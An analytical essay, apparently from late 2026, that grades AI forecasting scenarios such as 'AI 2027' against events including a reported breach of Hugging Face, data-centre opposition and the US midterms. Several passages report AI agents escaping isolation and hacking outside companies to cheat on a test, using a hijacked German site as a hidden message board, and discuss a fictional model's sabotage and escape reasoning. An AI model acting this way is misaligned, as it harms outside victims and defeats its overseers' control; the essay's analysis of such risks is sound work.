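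The industry also spent heavily on politics. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, at $250 million. White wrote that the two industries hoped to choose the lawmakers who would decide how, or whether, to regulate them. The money covered the whole election campaign and some of it came from cryptocurrency firms, so it was not simply a response to the breach. It does show that companies expected regulation to be an open question whatever happened in July.

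Regulators' reactions are harder to date than the companies'. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

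The FTC's investigation began in the summer, but it is unclear whether that was before or after July 21. The agency's interest in safety incidents suggests the breach at least affected what it asked for. But the breach doesn't explain the questions about privacy, and Anthropic had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, although it had disclosed incidents of its own. Delaware's November subpoena of OpenAI is more clearly connected to the breach.

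The main state laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

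New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, before the breach, but a timeline that lists laws by the date they take effect would put it five months after the breach and make it look like a response. The breach was too small to trigger either law's reporting rules, so a real response would be an amendment that lowered the threshold. For example, a state could require a report whenever an AI system breaks into another organisation's computers, even if nobody is hurt.

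### Opposition to data centres

Opposition to data centres produced far more visible action than the breach did, and it too was strong before July. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), published on May 13, reported a poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their local area, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed. CBS News' November exit polls also found big majorities against local data centres (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

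Mills reports that opponents of data centre development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests on the issue on November 3. They could have done this without near-unanimous support. If 70% of voters in each place had opposed development, opponents would have won all 41. These places were probably not typical, either, because someone had to care enough to put the question on the ballot.

It is also unclear how much this opposition is about AI. People who use chatbots may still vote against a data centre because they expect noise or higher electricity bills. Gallup asked about construction nearby, and people often oppose large buildings near their homes while accepting that they are needed somewhere. If one town rejects a project, the company can try the next county, so the opposition only starts to limit how much computing power AI companies can get when many places refuse.

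Protests against data centres tend to be local for the same reason. On October 21, for instance, people protested outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey, against a data centre belonging to the AI cloud company CoreWeave. This makes them hard to compare with the march of 10,000 people in Washington in *AI 2027*. Protests of 200 people in each of 50 towns would also total 10,000 and might influence 50 planning decisions, but the national news would have no single large crowd to film, and nobody would necessarily add up the numbers.

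### Did AI move votes?

The Democrats won control of Congress in November, and several accounts attributed the win partly to AI. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres had won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Republicans had long held all three governorships, and the three states are popular places to build data centres.

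Voters' explanations of their votes conflict. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that when his firm asked people what had driven their votes, AI was the least popular answer, at 1%. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority had told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue for them.

Both can be true if the questions were different enough. When voters can name several important issues, they can include data centres along with inflation, healthcare and the war with Iran, so each of the four could reach a majority. If they have to choose the one issue that decided their vote, they will usually leave data centres out. Many people also see "AI" and "data centres" as different subjects. Someone angry about a data centre's effect on household bills might choose the cost of living from Cygnal's list without thinking of AI.

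Gallup's survey before the election fits Cygnal's result better. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the election result.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1, for an AI sceptic, to 5, for an AI booster. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election were boosters, or 87%. That figure means little unless we know what share of all House Republicans were boosters. If 80% were, 15 chosen at random would include 12 boosters on average. In the Senate, two of the five defeated Republicans were boosters, which is 40%, though Newsweek gives it as 60%.

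Party affiliation makes it especially hard to tell whether politicians lost elections because they supported data centres. Newsweek found that data centres were the only AI subject on which a politician's party predicted their position. Republicans were more supportive, averaging 3.64 to Democrats' 1.97. In a year when voters turned against Republicans for any reason, supporters of data centres would therefore lose more often than opponents, even if no voter had considered the issue.

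The industry's poor record on election spending has the same weakness. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. The side that the super PACs backed had lost nine. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, about 73% of their spending in those races, and $28.3 million on the winning side. Nine or more losses would happen about 7% of the time if each race were an independent coin flip, but a national swing to the Democrats would hurt Republican candidates in all of the races at once. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans the AI groups supported lost.

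South Carolina's Senate race is the best single case for AI having affected votes. The Republican senator had received $4.5 million in AI money, and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek, the advertisements portrayed the senator as more concerned with promoting the President's data centre than with lowering the cost of living. Andrews won in one of the most surprising results of the night. But the attack worked by connecting the data centre to costs and corruption, so it is difficult to say how many votes AI moved by itself.

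A better test would compare places that were alike except for data centres. If two neighbouring counties voted the same way in 2024 and only one had a large data centre proposal in 2026, a bigger swing in that county would be some evidence that the proposal mattered. Repeating this comparison for a few hundred pairs would remove most of the national swing, which is still included in the lists of winners and losers.

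Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas, Michigan and elsewhere, told a Newsweek webinar that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" happening with AI. He said they felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control. This is one adviser's impression, but it fits the polls, in which distrust and fears about jobs were common before July and the breach barely changed people's priorities.

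AI could still affect policy without having decided many votes. Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician who supports stricter AI rules may win few votes by doing so, but is unlikely to lose many either, because so many people favour such rules. The main risk would come from the industry's political spending, which was of little obvious help to the candidates it backed in November.

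## How the chosen events and assumed reactions compare with the record

Parts of two scenarios can now be checked because the dates they cover have passed, although how many votes AI changed in 2026 is still hard to say. The scoring rules should be set before looking at the results, because rules chosen afterward can make almost any story look prescient or foolish.

### The scoring rules

1. Count only what a text states. *AI 2027* describes no AI agents breaking into another company in 2026, but it doesn't rule this out either, so the Hugging Face breach is not a miss.
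2. Mark anything dated 2027 or later "not yet due", however likely or unlikely it looks now.
3. Judge the kind of event separately from its date. If China stole a leading model in November 2027, *AI 2027* would be right about the theft and nine months too early.
4. Score only forecasts.

The fourth rule excludes most of the scenarios. The British worlds are exploratory, RAND's exercises are for training, and *AI 2040* is a recommendation. Citrini didn't offer its memo as a prediction, and Karnofsky's story has no dates to check. The story of the four hospital deaths is a forecast under changed assumptions, but its shocks begin in 2027. That leaves *What 2026 looks like* (the "2021 story" in the table) and *AI 2027*.

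| Question | Forecast | Record by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 2021 story: researchers tempt AIs into treachery in 2025 | Anthropic's blackmail test | Right |
| Event | 2021 story: AI propaganda reshapes politics from 2024 | Less than Kokotajlo expected | Mostly wrong |
| Event | *AI 2027*: by late 2025, no unprompted replies as extreme as Sydney's | Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Doubtful |
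| Event | *AI 2027*: China steals a model, February 2027 | Researchers hacked OpenAI, September 2026 | Not yet due |
| Harm | *AI 2027*: no statement about escaped AIs harming outsiders in 2026 | Hugging Face breach | Nothing to score |
| First to know | *AI 2027*: the company's own researchers, September 2027 | Hugging Face, the victim | Not yet due |
| Disclosure route | *AI 2027*: leaked memo, October 2027 | Victim, company and journalists | Not yet due |
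| Size of reaction | 2021 story: treachery tests shock few people | Press coverage and a dispute among specialists | Right |
| Size of reaction | *AI 2027*: 10,000 protest in Washington, late 2026 | Mostly local protests against data centres | Open until December 31 |
| Size of reaction | *AI 2027* and its team: 4% name AI as the top problem in 2027, 20% after the leak | 1% in September 2026 | Not yet due |
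| Effect | *AI 2027*: China starts merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | Its leading companies still compete | Wrong on the date |
| Effect | *AI 2027*: subpoenas and an oversight committee, October 2027 | Subpoenas from two agencies; a Senate investigation | Not yet due |

Only five of the twelve rows have a result, which is too few for a meaningful percentage.

The "doubtful" verdict is debatable. The AI Futures Project listed Grok's outburst as a potential counterexample, but its forecast had excluded replies that users encouraged, and Grok's posts were partly prompted and partly unprompted. The outburst also came in July rather than late 2025. The chatbot conversations in the lawsuits over users' deaths may be a better counterexample. If the families' account is right, those replies did far more damage than Sydney's, though OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case.

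*AI 2027* was more clearly wrong about China's AI projects. In the scenario, the General Secretary begins nationalising AI research in mid-2026, and the process takes about a year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) thought in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they would probably have heard by August if this had started. In December, Nardo (2026) noted in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing independently.

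The theft of Agent-2 isn't due until February, but one of its preconditions, weak security at the leading company, already seems to hold. *AI 2027* assumes that by mid-2026 this company can keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled employees but not a determined state. Lifland and colleagues doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached even that level, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. A month later, security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Stealing secrets is easier than stealing a model's weights, and in *AI 2027* China steals secrets for years before it takes Agent-2.

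### Does the breach contradict Agent-4's decision to stay?

Agent-4 stays in its data centre because if it escaped, it would lose OpenBrain's trust and the chance to design its successor. OpenAI's agents did break out. But Agent-4 makes its choice in September 2027, so nothing that happened in 2026 can refute it. Its reasoning also wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's agents, which were trying to cheat on a test that would soon be over and had no future role to protect.

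The breach shows a possibility the story leaves out, that an AI might escape as a step toward some other goal. OpenBrain's safety team can test whether Agent-2 could survive after an escape, but not whether it would "want" to. OpenAI's agents escaped without showing any wish to survive or be free. They broke into other computers in order to cheat, and a team looking only for an urge to escape could easily have missed the break-ins.

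*AI 2027* contained most of what was needed to predict this. It explains that the training that teaches Agent-1 to code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. OpenAI found that its own training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. Yet in the story's August 2027, officials still consider a rogue AI unlikely, and the intelligence agencies mainly fear that one would seek protection from a foreign adversary. Real officials would find it harder to be so relaxed, because they have already seen hundreds of agents attack an American company for the sake of a test score.

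### How well do companies keep secrets?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its suspicions about Agent-4 inside the company until a whistleblower leaks a memo about them. In the main events of July 2026, by contrast, the victim spoke first, and OpenAI admitted its part a day after working out what it was.

The cases that nobody outside had noticed more closely match Agent-4's sabotage, which has no outside victim. OpenAI staff saw agents misbehaving in May and June, but the public didn't hear about it until August. Another case surfaced in September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hacked into a German website in May and used it as a message board. Company officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps". If "weeks" means at least two, they knew before OpenAI published its long report on the Hugging Face breach.

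The record supports the assumption that a company will keep an embarrassing incident quiet when it can, but gives less support to the assumption that the incident stays secret until an insider leaks it. OpenAI's staff disclosed the first escapes themselves, at a conference, after the breach had drawn attention to the company. Reuters may have had an inside source for the German case, which would make it a small leak like the one in the story.

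A secret that can come out in several ways is less likely to last. Suppose there is a 17% chance that an insider talks within nine months, and an independent 30% chance that a victim or outside investigator discovers the secret in that time. The chance that it survives is then 0.83 × 0.70, or 58%, compared with 83% if only an insider could reveal it. Agent-4 avoids the risk of outside discovery only as long as it leaves no traces outside the data centre.

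### Did the evidence fail to alarm people?

The 2021 story was right about contrived tests. After the blackmail experiment, people mostly argued about what it meant, and there is little sign that many changed their minds. The Hugging Face breach also happened during a test, but it affected a real company, so nobody could dismiss the whole incident as fiction. Sceptics instead blamed OpenAI's poor security, which let them accept that the incident was serious without concluding much about the AI's motives.

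Whether the public was alarmed depends on the measure. Hardly anyone told Gallup that AI was the country's top problem, but Hashim and colleagues cited a September poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Kokotajlo gave no measure in 2021, so a reader could call the story right about 2026 based on Gallup's figure or wrong based on the other poll. This is a reason to give the story credit only for the tests it describes.

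Congress reacted slowly at first, partly because the Senate was in recess until September 14. On September 10, International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reported that the Senate was investigating OpenAI. The same day, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, described lawmakers "jolted awake" by a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold's sources thought only one AI safety bill had a chance before 2027, a bipartisan bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Four days later, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, still described a lack of agreement.

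The researcher who resigned is the nearest real parallel to the whistleblower in *AI 2027*. Both are insiders who get a response from politicians. But the fictional whistleblower hands over a secret memo about a particular model, while the researcher's warning was about what colleagues believed. Lawmakers had also had seven weeks to hear about the breach by then, which may have made them more willing to listen.

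The two sides of the argument also differed from those in *AI 2027*. After the fictional leak, the technology industry insists that America is in an arms race it has to win, and Congress doesn't accept this. In September 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. President Trump answered that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The fictional scene is set in October 2027, and company leaders may well change their position before then. Still, a writer in early 2025 who was choosing the most likely next step would probably not have written that the companies would ask for restraint and the President would refuse.

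### Is the 4% forecast on course?

The share of Americans who name AI as the top problem would have to rise about fourfold from its September 2026 level to reach 4% in 2027. The team had evidently expected some of that rise by now. In August, Lifland and colleagues called public salience, how prominent AI is in people's minds, their "biggest predictive error". They wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed much more salient to them than a year earlier even though the survey results hadn't changed.

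The forecasters may be right that Gallup's question is a poor measure of attention, but anyone who switches measures after a missed forecast can always find one that changed as predicted. A fairer approach is to keep counting the old forecast and add a new one with its own number and date.

The forecast looks better as a reply to the host of AI Explained, who had expected more public discontent about AIs that hack on their own. In July 2026, AIs hacked a company on their own, and Gallup's figure stayed at or below 1%. The breach was public, so secrecy can't explain the small response. That leaves the team's other reason, that the poll is hard to move. Metaculus forecasters had expected 19.3% by January 2028, so if the figure stays low, the team's forecast will have been much closer than theirs.

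The forecast's wording is unclear about whether it refers to the highest month or the yearly average, which needs to be settled before the results arrive. For example, a leak late in the year could leave AI at 1% in eleven of 2027's monthly surveys and 5% in the twelfth. The forecast would then be about right judged by the highest month but far too high judged by the average of 1.3%.

### How the forecasters graded themselves

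In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace overall. They didn't use the unweighted average, 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they didn't want one subject to dominate. They later revised the overall figure to about 75%, and by August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

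The rise doesn't necessarily mean AI sped up, because the August grading dropped some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. Individual measures can also jump. A member of the team, replying on the blog Second Thoughts, said company valuation had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to about on trend within a few months.

These figures provide little information about shocks because they mostly measure things like revenue, computing power and coding ability, which usually change gradually. Public attention may change suddenly. If a poll hasn't moved, extending its current pace into the future implies that the public will never react, which is implausible.

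A slower pace of AI progress can also move an event to a different point in the election cycle, which could change how the public reacts. The memo leak in *AI 2027* comes 30 months after the scenario's publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach that stage after 40 months, in August 2028, about three months before a presidential election.

In August the team also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This makes the dates easier to interpret, but grading them in future won't test the team's beliefs about how governments react. Nardo made a similar point, describing the political response as an external input to the team's models.

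Nardo argued more broadly that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts had held up in both stories, while most of his political and cultural ones had not. The propaganda, the merger of Chinese AI projects and the Gallup figure fit this pattern. The muted reaction to treachery tests doesn't, and Nardo lists it as neither a hit nor a miss. That prediction may have been easier to get right because it assumed people would go on much as before.

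### Jan Kulveit's bet

In April 2028, outside judges will decide whether *AI 2027* is less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*, settling a bet of Kulveit's $800 against the team's $100. The judges will be drawn from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the researcher Daniel Eth and the top three AIs at the time.

The *AI 2027* team's announcement doesn't define accuracy, and the result may depend on the definition. By April 2028, the story's dates for the theft, the leak and the backlash will all have passed. If AI has advanced at 75% of the story's pace, it will have reached only the story's July 2027 stage, before Agent-4 exists. Judges who go strictly by dates would then mark most of the later chapters wrong, while those who care more about the order of events might be much more lenient. Judges will also have to decide which of the two endings to score.

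Kokotajlo told Collier that the newer story was easier because it looks fewer years ahead, but harder because it passes through more technological changes. The bet covers both stories as a whole, so its result won't show who was right about public reaction. Neither will the team's other confirmed bet, $100 at even odds against Diego Basch on whether AIs reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028.

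### Objections to scoring stories

Some claims are too vague to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and the AI Futures Project counted this as correct because releases had sped up. A reader objected that he had taken it to mean retraining every day or week. He also pointed out that the team had graded the size of the leading company's advantage, now 0–2 months instead of 3–9, without saying which company was ahead. Other claims were easy to get right, such as the description of how companies train models to follow written rules, which the team acknowledged was already true when it published the story.

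It makes sense not to score vague claims, but many claims in *AI 2027* have numbers and dates. It predicted a score of 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, and the best result was 74.5%. Even with claims this specific, people can describe the same lag differently. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" because reality was only about a month behind. A commenter replied that the scenario had come out only about four months before August, so a month's delay meant progress was 20–25% slower than predicted.

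Hindsight makes it hard to judge how accurate the 2021 story was. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that it could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", but a reader who knows what happened will recognise the accurate passages and may skim the rest. Kokotajlo suggested to Collier that people ask how far-fetched they would have found the story in 2021, but few people can answer that reliably. Forecasts that other people wrote down at the time are better evidence. For example, respondents to a survey about 2025 expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of the year, and the result was 81%, so the team's optimism was widely shared. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project also invited people to predict public opinion, which should allow the same comparison for reactions.

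Selective matching is the most serious problem when comparing a story's shocks with real events, because the news is full of shocks. If a story contains 200 details and each has a one-in-ten chance of resembling something that happens, about 20 will match by luck. In March 2027 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains its model on tasks that it and "a thousand other copies" have to solve together. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the message board. These events could be counted as a match, even though OpenBrain orders its copies to cooperate and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

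One remedy is to say in advance what evidence would change each verdict. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a different set of predictions, from a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade, and lists what would reverse each rating. For *AI 2027*, proof that China had secretly begun merging its AI projects in mid-2026 would reverse the verdict on that prediction, and a march of 10,000 people in Washington before the end of December would settle the one about protests.

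Short, dated predictions avoid much of this trouble. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. It predicted a backlash against data centres in the United States that would affect the 2026 elections, and gave itself partial credit because the backlash became a campaign issue. That prediction came closer to the year's most visible public reaction than *AI 2027*, in which the only mass protest in 2026 is about AI in general and follows fears about jobs. But a one-line prediction doesn't explain how the backlash would start or whom it would help. Kokotajlo said stories complement such forecasts and are certain to get many details wrong, which is a fair defence as long as readers count those errors along with the details that came true.

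### Did powerful readers change the outcome?

Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The committee members in *AI 2027* who vote to keep using Agent-4 make a similar argument. In the ending where they win the vote, humans go extinct. In the other ending, the fictional Vice President wins an election after the slowdown.

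Vance's answer shows that he took the race with China seriously, but it can't show where he got the idea, since plenty of officials worried about China without reading the scenario. He may have found an argument there that he already accepted, in which case the story's warning about misalignment had less effect on him than its account of the race.

The influence on Congress is easier to trace. On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He said that companies which automated AI research would have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and that humans would then be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). *AI 2027* uses the same comparison for OpenBrain's staff in September 2027. The senators also heard from METR's president, whose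 written testimony emphasised what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). If the hearing leads to a law, it will be hard to say how much *AI 2027* contributed.

A forecast is harder to score later if it influences the events it predicts. *AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", but its authors also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future. If Congress, partly persuaded by Kokotajlo, required companies to report dangerous findings about their internal models, OpenBrain's secret would be much harder to keep. The leak of October 2027 might then never happen, and the forecast would be wrong partly because people had listened to it.

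The excuse that people read the scenario and changed their plans could be made for every miss, so it needs evidence, such as an official who cited the scenario as a reason for a particular decision. Vance's interview doesn't qualify, because he described no decision. The excuse also doesn't cover the miss on China unless someone shows that Chinese leaders read the scenario and changed their plans.
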